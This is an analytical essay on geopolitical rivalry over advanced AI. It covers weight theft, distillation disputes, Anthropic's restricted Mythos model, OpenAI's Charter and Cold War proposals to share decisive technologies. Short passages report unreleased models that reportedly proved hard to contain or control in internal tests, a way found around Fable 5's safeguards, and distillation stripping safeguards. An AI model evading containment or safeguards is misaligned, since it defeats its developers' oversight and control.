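Part of the reason is technical. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, distinguishes ordinary cloud data centres from those that train AI. Training centres pack specialised chips close together and can use more than 100,000 of them for a single model. Damaging a training centre only delays a future system, whereas damaging a cloud centre can interrupt services at once.

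The same institute estimates that answering users' queries with a finished model takes about half the power of a training facility. An advisor that served only a few officials would presumably need far less. Companies are also converting many conventional data centres to AI work, so the owner might have many places to run the advisor.

The political differences are larger. Iran struck American property in two countries that have no nuclear weapons, during a war in which the United States was already bombing it. An American strike on China would hit the territory of a nuclear power, and might come in peacetime. The United States did not respond to the Gulf attacks with nuclear weapons, but that is weak evidence of how China would respond to an attack on its own territory.

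The legal case for striking a project in advance would be weaker too. Buzatu argues that commercial data centres supporting military AI may be lawful targets in some circumstances. A site usually qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. It would be hard to show that a data centre training an unfinished advisor meets the first condition. In peacetime the attacker would also need a lawful reason to use force at all, and a forecast of the advice a rival might one day receive would be a weak justification.

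## Copying a rival's system: weight theft and distillation

A state that fears a rival's superintelligent advisor may find it much safer to steal a copy than to bomb the data centre that runs it.

In the earlier example, two states share ten periods of benefits. If the fearful state would lose 2 units by going to war, it should attack once there is more than a 20% chance that only the rival will have a working advisor. Suppose the advisor has a 50% chance of working. If the fearful state also has a 60% chance of stealing a usable copy in time, the chance that only the rival will have a working advisor falls from 50% to 20%, and waiting becomes as good as attacking. This calculation leaves out how the owner might react to the theft.

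### What a thief would get

A thief who steals a system's weights has the system itself. RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) warned that stealing the weights would give an attacker "direct access to the crown jewels" of a developer's work, because they result from the developer's whole investment in data, algorithms and computing power.

The thief still needs chips to run the system. With a tenth as many as the owner, it could ask only about a tenth as many questions a day. That would be a serious handicap in AI research, where the owner might want advice on thousands of experiments, but it would hardly matter to a government with a few dozen questions about war and diplomacy. The owner also knows how it trained the system and can build a better one, which the thief may be unable to do.

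Distillation needs only a system's answers. A developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and uses the answers to train a weaker "student". In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them to produce 10,750 training examples in two languages, and using these to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, includes the project. Distillation lets a developer reuse one expensive answer many times, but the student doesn't acquire all of the teacher's abilities, and training it still takes computing power.

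Rivals could distil an advisor that answered questions from paying customers. If only a few officials could use it, rivals would mainly have to steal the weights. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner told the US Senate that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use (Toner, 2026). An advisor's owner would face the same trade-off with much more at stake.

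Distillation might also work worse on an advisor than on today's models. Developers can test whether the computer code a student learns from is correct, but they would struggle to notice if it learned to write like a brilliant strategist without being right. Distillation also takes time. In Bostrom's example of a fast race, the final stage before superintelligence takes three months. A rival that needed four months to collect answers and train a student would still be imitating an earlier system when the leader finished.

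Spies could also steal an advisor's answers rather than the system itself. A weapon design is useful to anyone who can build the weapon, and a list of the owner's questions would show what the owner was planning. Such a list might even reassure a rival if every question was about vaccines and the rival believed the list was complete.

### The 2026 dispute over distillation

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said it had been a victim. Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the security and law site Lawfare.

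On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on distillation that named six Chinese AI companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the accusations against each. The agencies said DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against four American model families since late 2024. In a passage that CyberScoop quotes, they called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls short of accusing Beijing of ordering them.

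China rejected the claims the next day, as the Associated Press (2026) reported, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called them a deliberate attack on the country's AI development. At talks with US officials in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

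The Chinese defence has some merit. Distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers also now build products on Chinese models. But these models are open, meaning that their developers offer them for others to build on, so using them requires no fraudulent accounts.

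The two sides also disagree about how much distillation explains Chinese models' progress in narrowing the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai project fits the second view, since its few thousand examples improved a large model that Alibaba had already trained. But the alleged campaigns of 2025 and 2026 were far larger, and the public evidence doesn't show how good the Chinese models would be without them.

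The advisory disputes DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. How much Chinese developers depend on distillation affects how much Washington has to fear. If they depend on answers from American models, they can follow closely but will struggle to take the lead, so a surprise Chinese advisor is less likely. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued in an April memo that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But if distillation is only a minor factor, stopping it would do little to restore the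 American lead.

Kratsios also warned that distillation lets developers strip out a model's safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A distilled advisor might therefore be less reliable than the original and more willing to answer dangerous questions.

The US agencies suggested that American companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. This would also harm honest users. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a company's detector flags 90% of distillers and 1% of everyone else. About eleven in twelve flagged accounts would be innocent. If a government altered its advisor's answers in this way, its allies would have reason to distrust the answers they received.

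The dispute is limited evidence about strategic theft, because the accused are companies with ordinary commercial reasons to want good models cheaply. They might behave the same way even if nobody in Beijing feared American superintelligence.

### How well developers protect their weights

RAND's 2024 report is now largely outdated as a description of security at AI companies, but people in the field still use its five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL1 can keep out amateurs. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 should stop a highly capable state that has made the theft a top priority. The report also identified 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

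The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories had just about finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3. Laboratories don't publish this information, so the estimate is partly guesswork. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described an April 2025 report containing equally serious concerns about the datacenters where companies train their models.

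In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda drawn up with the help of more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. They say AI security is falling further behind as organisations adopt AI faster. They want standards that spell out what each level from SL3 to SL5 requires. Without such standards, a company that says it has reached SL5 can't easily prove it. They also want parallel standards for training methods and design ideas, which may be valuable even without the weights.

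Companies also have a commercial reason to stop short of the highest level of security. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that their security teams want stronger protection but try not to slow development. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help. She recommends that any US government AGI project set up a division to plan for crises, including the theft of its weights.

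An advisor that served only a few officials should be easier to protect than a commercial product, because its owner could keep it in one guarded building with no outside connections. But an owner worried about bombing would want copies elsewhere, and each copy would give thieves another target. If each site had an independent 5% chance per year of having its weights stolen, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be 5% with one site and about 23% with five.

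### Threatening to punish theft

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national deterrence strategy as the top priority in AI security. Under this strategy, the US government would decide in advance how to respond to the theft or sabotage of American AI, for example with sanctions or diplomatic measures. It would keep the detailed plan secret and publish a vaguer warning. At present, a foreign government might reasonably think the risk of stealing weights is acceptable, because the US government hasn't said how it would respond and private companies own the systems.

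Gekker and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties with deterrence. The United States can usually work out who carried out a major cyber operation but has more trouble proving it publicly. A very specific threat could force it to escalate, while a vague one might not be believed. Publicly treating AI systems as strategic assets could draw attention to their value and their weaknesses. The ten priorities they rank as most cost-effective do not include a deterrence strategy.

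The punishment needed to deter theft could be very large. Suppose a stolen system is worth 100 to the thief, and the theft has a 50% chance of success. If the owner has a 50% chance of identifying the thief and responding, the response must inflict a loss of more than 100 for the thief to expect a net loss. Sanctions could easily inflict that loss on a company that wants a cheaper product, but they would be much less likely to deter a state that believed a rival's advisor would end its independence.

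In July US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, would be "on the table" when covert, industrial-scale distillation amounts to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). An article at Just Security argues that the government has to act because companies' technical defences won't deter Chinese laboratories, and that the copied abilities could end up in Chinese military and intelligence systems. Writers at Lawfare doubted that the earlier White House plan would frighten those laboratories.

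### Does theft make war less likely?

Theft could stabilise a rivalry by preventing a monopoly. Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to defend its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's, and if the theft happens early enough, no state has a monopoly to defend. The thief can also test the stolen system and may find it less impressive than feared.

The history of the atomic bomb offers some support for this. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. The theft ended the American monopoly sooner, and neither side attacked the other. But losing the monopoly did make the United States hurry. Five months after the Soviet test, President Truman ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb to go ahead.

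An AI developer might hurry too. In the race model, a theft that halves a narrow lead also halves the leader's precautions, unless the follower becomes less afraid of losing. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that only a healthy lead would give the United States and its allies a margin of error in the dangerous period around superintelligence. This is a good argument for protecting weights if the leader would use its lead to work on safety, but a much weaker one if the leader would keep racing anyway. A rival that expects to be dominated also has no reason to value the leader's margin.

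An owner that expects a rival to steal a copy of its advisor within months can have a reason to attack, because it has only those months to exploit its advantage. A theft that has already happened may not restrain an owner that doesn't know about it, and the owner might issue an ultimatum in the belief that it has the only advisor. The thief could prevent this by revealing its copy, but that would mean admitting to the theft and inviting retaliation.

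*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, illustrates how weight theft could escalate. China steals the weights of the leading American company's system. The US government tightens the company's security, and the president authorises cyberattacks on China's main AI developer. The attacks do little serious damage because China has already hardened its data centres. Both countries also move military forces around Taiwan. As fiction, the scenario isn't evidence of what governments would do, but each step is a plausible response to the one before.

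American limits on chip exports and Chinese distillation may already be driving each other. The limits make distillation more attractive to Chinese developers who are short of computing power, and distillation makes the limits less effective. In November 2026 the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

How much theft changes the balance also depends on how easily a rival could catch up without it. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some people expect rivals to imitate breakthroughs quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and more expensive. The leader loses little from a theft if imitation is easy, but the harder imitation is, the more a theft helps the follower and the more reason the leader has to be alarmed and to retaliate.

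The danger of copying probably depends most on when it happens. Copying that keeps rivals close is unlikely to start a war while their systems are still far from giving either side a decisive advantage, and the distillation dispute has so far led to accusations and threats of sanctions. The theft of a finished superintelligent advisor would be much more dangerous, because the owner would lose an advantage it already had and could ask the advisor how to retaliate.

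Jacob Stokes, in his CNAS study, wants the United States to prepare to carry out this kind of theft in case China develops AGI first. He thinks China's own alleged record of stealing American technology would justify this legally and morally, but he notes that for decades American intelligence agencies haven't been organised to steal technological secrets. Preparing now would give Washington an alternative to bombing, but it could also lead Chinese developers to keep their best models secret for fear of theft. Most of the leading Chinese models that outsiders know about have open weights, so American researchers can currently download and study them. Without that access, Washington would know less about how close China was to a superintelligent advisor.

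## When a company keeps its strongest model to itself

A company can keep its best model private because it fears theft or misuse by customers. Anthropic gave misuse as its reason on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos is a partial real example of an advantage that outsiders could see but not share, because anyone could read about the model but only organisations that Anthropic chose could use it.

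Mythos is only a partial example because it was not a superintelligent advisor. It could carry out attacks and not just describe them, the best human hackers could still match it, and its most alarming advantage was in a single field. But foreign governments had some of the same worries, since whoever used Mythos might learn about weaknesses in their banks and power grids before those governments did.

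### Who could use it

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had models as good.

This shared some of the benefits without sharing the model. If Mythos finds a security flaw in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the fix protects everyone who installs it, including governments that Anthropic would never allow to use the model. But the partners learn about the flaw first, and software that none of them maintains may go unchecked. Anthropic also wrote that such capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead in AI technology", which is unlikely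 to have reassured Beijing.

### How large the lead was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the same trend.

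Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but companies were also spending far more to find them. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already searched with other AI tools.

Before this analysis, outsiders had disagreed about whether Mythos was any better than GPT-5.5. The sceptics were roughly right about an early version, but Glasswing members had a much stronger one, and several of the available tests were too easy to show the difference. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a critic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. A few could, including the British government's AI Security Institute, whose *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos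 Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a step up from earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. Most governments had to rely on such reports.

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic had a weaker model answer requests that seemed to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. Approved users got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of these restrictions removed. The public therefore got most of the model's general ability, but only a chosen group kept access to the hacking ability that had caused the alarm. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access that security professionals could apply for.

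### How outsiders responded

Most of the documented responses were requests for access, though some of the evidence comes from unnamed officials. Even the US government had to ask for access. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing how federal agencies could use the model while the government was trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

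The White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic denied that there was a shortage. Organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported, and in early June Anthropic expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments.

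Germany's central bank called for access. A European Commission spokesman told reporters that the EU would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers to enforce its AI rules began in August, according to IAPP. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own cybersecurity model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that by 1 June Anthropic had agreed to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that in September ENISA had only recently begun testing, and without the latest version. With a superintelligent advisor, a three-month delay could remove much of the value of access.

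Some governments focused on the danger instead. India's finance minister called an emergency meeting and told banks to share information about threats, according to ORF Middle East. The Swiss financial regulator warned that making such models widely available without controls would itself be a systemic risk.

At unofficial talks in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank also pressed Anthropic officials for access to the model, and they refused. US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and the White House National Security Council was alarmed, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times report. Asking for access may therefore make others more suspicious of a rival, even if shared access would have satisfied it.

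In June the Chinese security company 360 announced what it called an equivalent to Mythos. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, said such a powerful weapon "cannot be held only by others" (Quartz, 2026). He warned of "one-way transparency", meaning that Americans could search Chinese systems for weaknesses while China could not do the same to American systems. Zhou admitted that China's underlying models were still 20–30% behind, but said 360 made up for this by combining them with its own security data and expertise. The company claimed to have found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105.

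Zhou's speech is the clearest public example of someone using Mythos to justify an effort to match it, but Mythos probably didn't cause the effort. Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) described 360 as a would-be competitor just 17 days after Anthropic's announcement, and the company presumably needed longer than that to build its tools. Zhou also had a product to sell. OpenAI had a similar commercial reason to release GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it also limited to vetted users at first, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Counters Anthropic’s Mythos With GPT-5.4-Cyber Launch*.

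### Models that only their makers have seen

By November the gap between public and private models had become a larger issue. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

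Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Keeping a model internal may reduce misuse by customers, but it gives rivals little evidence of what the model can do. They might hear about a single result, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented using an unreleased version of Claude. That would show that the model can help with at least one extraordinarily hard problem, but not whether it could find a submarine or plan a negotiation. A cautious government might assume that it could.

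A rival with a fairly good estimate of a lead may still prepare for a much larger one. The best estimate is that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, but Epoch AI's interval leaves about a 5% chance that it was more than 13 months ahead. Suppose each month by which a rival underestimates the lead hurts it 19 times as much as each month by which it overestimates the lead. The rival should then prepare as if it knew the lead was 13 months, because the two risks balance at that point (5% × 19 = 95% × 1).

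That estimate concerned a model that dozens of organisations had used. The range would be wider for an internal model, so a rival that feared underestimating the lead would prepare for one even further above its best guess. The company could say that its private model was unimpressive, but it would have reason to say so whether or not it was true. If the company noticed the rival's extra effort, it might speed up as well.

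In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams are more careful when none of them knows who is ahead. But when a company keeps its strongest model to itself, a rival has good reason to think it is behind and doesn't know how far.

Secrecy may also leave the company's own government unsure what the model can do. A June 2026 executive order asks American developers to let government agencies test their models for 30 days before release, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The tests are voluntary, and a model the company never planned to release would have no release date to trigger them.

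### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter offers a possible remedy. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

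In the race model, a follower that really stopped competing would let the leader take full precautions. The follower might also contribute researchers and computing power to the safety work.

Deciding when the promise applies is difficult. The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would have to conclude for itself that a competitor was closer to AGI, shared its values and took safety seriously, and then give up its own attempt. Lowering its estimate of the competitor's chances from 51% to 49% could take them below the suggested threshold, and nobody can forecast AGI that precisely. OpenAI would also need to know what the competitor's internal models could do, and the competitor might not want to show them to a company that could still decide to keep racing.

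The promise might not cover a superintelligent advisor. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and an advisor that only answers questions is arguably not highly autonomous. OpenAI could keep the promise as worded and still compete with a company whose advisor was about to give that company an enormous advantage.

OpenAI was still publishing the Charter in 2025, but it is unclear how much the clause influences the company's decisions in late 2026. The company is not known to have invoked it. In November 2023, after dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger, but not because it judged Anthropic to be close to AGI.

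Mythos was not a proper test either, because being months ahead at hacking does not mean being close to AGI. Still, OpenAI responded to a safety-conscious competitor's lead by releasing a product of its own. If both companies now have extraordinary internal models, the clause may be even less useful, since it is written for a race with a clear leader. Two nearly level companies could each reasonably say that the other is not ahead, even though companies are most tempted to cut corners when a race is close.

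Altman has since praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, according to Mills. Such limits would not require any company to admit it had lost.

### What firms can do and what only states can

A company that falls behind can race, hire its rival's researchers, copy the rival's model through distillation, or lobby. Companies lobbied Anthropic for access to Mythos, and some reportedly lobbied the US government against an earlier version of the June order that would have allowed longer testing. Researchers move between AI companies for many reasons, so it is hard to tell how much hiring was a response to Mythos.

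A firm usually has less to fear from a rival's success than a state does. It may lose customers, but it can often buy access to the better model and build products on it. The rival also has a reason to end secrecy, because it can earn money by selling access. This could change if the owner of a superintelligent advisor made more by using it privately, for example to design the next model or trade on financial markets, than by selling access. Competitors might then be shut out permanently, and their incentives would become more like those of a state that fears its rival.

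Only a state can forbid a company to serve foreigners, legally compel it to open its model to inspectors, or go to war over it. On 12 June, just three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day.

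The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with senior officials, though it is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, so it was not retaliating for being excluded, but the case shows that a company's complaint can lead a government to shut down another company's product.

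On 3 June, nine days before the shutdown, Chatham House warned that countries that sided with a superpower might still lack the best models in a crisis. A European Commission spokesman responded to the shutdown by saying that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reported, and the Commission called the episode another reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty. If a company offered foreigners access to a superintelligent advisor, they would have to trust the company's government as well, because it could withdraw the offer overnight.

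## Two Cold War offers to share a decisive technology

The United States twice offered to share a technology that might have decided its rivalry with the Soviet Union. In 1946 it proposed to put atomic energy, and eventually its own bombs, under international control. In the 1980s President Ronald Reagan offered to share a shield against nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders rejected both offers, which would have required them to trust the United States when they had the most to fear from it.

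### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as US representative to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. He had adapted it from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which experts led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had drafted for the State Department that spring.

Baruch wanted an international authority to own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and to license and inspect the rest. According to his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), this would make inspection easier because the mere fact that a government was running a dangerous plant would be a warning, and inspectors would not have to work out what it meant to do with the plant. The authority would also do research on atomic explosives, which nobody else would be allowed to do, so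 that it would know enough to recognise cheating.

Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no great power could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect them. Baruch thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing. But he worried that once the authority had plants around the world, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

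The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its full production know-how only once the system of control was working and the punishments were in place. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its secrets much earlier, since one of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. The United States could therefore learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the plan, having given up little itself. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a "hidden U.S. veto".

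Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. He said the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

### Gromyko's reply and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first agree not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy all existing ones within three months. The Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) reported in a secret cable that Gromyko wanted a committee to consider policing and sanctions. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

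In July Gromyko argued that making atomic weapons was incompatible with using atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, according to Papers Past's *Soviet’s Proposal*. This was a reasonable objection to a plan that let the United States keep making bombs while other countries opened their mines to inspectors. But the Soviet Union was building a bomb, and Gromyko's own plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check whether it was.

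The two sides moved slightly closer that autumn. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any verification. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to documents from his files described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The dispute over punishment remained because these bodies would operate within the Security Council's framework, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

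At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, so the vote achieved nothing, and the plan was dead by early 1947, according to a history published by OSTI, part of the US Department of Energy.

The veto received much attention, but Zaidi and Dafoe think it probably had no strategic value. If a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, and other countries could make that threat whatever the Security Council decided.

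### Why the order mattered

Because only one of the two countries had the bomb, either order of steps left one side exposed. The order would have mattered less if both had had the bomb, or neither. Suppose, for illustration, that completing the agreement is worth 10 to each side, but a side that makes its concessions first loses 30 if the other backs out. It should go first only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that the other will follow, and neither government trusted the other that much.

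Smaller steps would reduce the trust required. If the two sides took turns and neither risked losing more than 3, each would need only about a 23% chance that the agreement would be completed. But some concessions are hard to divide. The United States could dismantle its bombs one at a time, whereas the Soviet Union could not make the location of a secret plant secret again once inspectors had seen it.

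Inspection also put openness in conflict with security. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a form of monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Openness was risky for the United States too, because the Soviets might learn how few bombs it had. The United States had demobilised much of its army and relied on those bombs to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

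Baruch said that a country asked to give up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". He meant the United States, but the Soviet Union could have said much the same about being asked to give up its secrecy.

### The case for attacking instead

Some Americans wanted to use the US atomic monopoly while it lasted. Generals including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay argued for using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening the Soviet Union with atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a well-known pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war.

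In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, a letter to Truman dated 23 July 1946, Wallace (1946) called preventive war "not only immoral, but stupid". He thought the United States might well destroy the main Soviet cities, but the Red Army would then occupy continental Europe, and the Americans would have to decide whether to bomb European cities as well. He also believed that only a dictatorship could make Americans fight such a war. According to Papers Past, when the letter became public in September, the secretaries of war and the navy denied that any school of American military thinking advocated preventive war. Statements by several generals during the American atomic monopoly seem to contradict that denial.

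Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home. Many officials thought diplomacy and alliances could contain the Soviet Union. American planners also expected that in a general war, the Soviet Union would be able to occupy Europe for at least a year. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and its planners did not know where to drop them.

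Overconfidence about the atomic monopoly also helped prevent an attack. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and officials who thought they had years left felt little pressure to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that good information about Soviet progress might have made war more likely.

These reasons also help explain Soviet resistance to inspection. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal the sites that American planners could not find, while the United States still had its bombs. Wallace also warned Truman about this danger. An inspector's report could have helped enforce the agreement or choose targets, and Moscow had no way to prevent the second use.

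### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

Reagan still regarded the 1946 offer as proof of American good faith. When he met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 October 1986, he recalled that the United States had once been the only country with nuclear weapons. He said it could have dictated to the whole world but had offered to give up its weapons, and Gorbachev said he would like to turn to his next question.

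President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles, partly based in space. According to the Nuclear Museum, Reagan proposed at his first summit with Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in 1985, that if either the United States or the Soviet Union developed such a system, it should share it with the other.

In Reykjavik, Reagan went further and offered to sign a treaty at once. The two countries would eliminate their ballistic missiles, and the United States would commit itself to sharing the benefits of missile defence. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the idea of sharing seriously. According to the American notes, published as the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he said the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or milk factories. He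 said that sharing its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution" and was not going to happen.

Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev answered that he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan added the next morning that the United States would share its research out of self-interest, because the technology would threaten nobody if everyone had it. This was a better argument than an appeal to trust, but it assumed that the United States preferred no advantage to a large one, which Gorbachev doubted.

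### How a shield can look like a weapon

A shield that could not stop a full-scale attack might still stop most of the retaliation after a first strike. Suppose a country has 10,000 nuclear warheads and its enemy has a shield that stops 90% of them. If the country fires first, 1,000 get through. But if the enemy attacks first and destroys 90% of the warheads on the ground, only 1,000 remain to fire back, and 100 get through. Even 100 would be a catastrophe, but a leader who already expected war might see a strong reason to strike first.

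Such a shield is more effective against fewer missiles. If both sides halve their arsenals and the percentages stay the same, only 50 warheads get through after a first strike. Gorbachev therefore had a reason to tie deep cuts to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences. He told Reagan that while the two countries were disarming, neither should be able to act behind the other's back.

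In response, Reagan proposed eliminating ballistic missiles before either side deployed defences, so that a shield could not protect an attacker from missile retaliation. He compared the shield to the gas masks people kept after the world had outlawed poison gas. Gorbachev also worried that space weapons could hit targets on the ground. Reagan said missiles would always be a quicker and surer way to do that.

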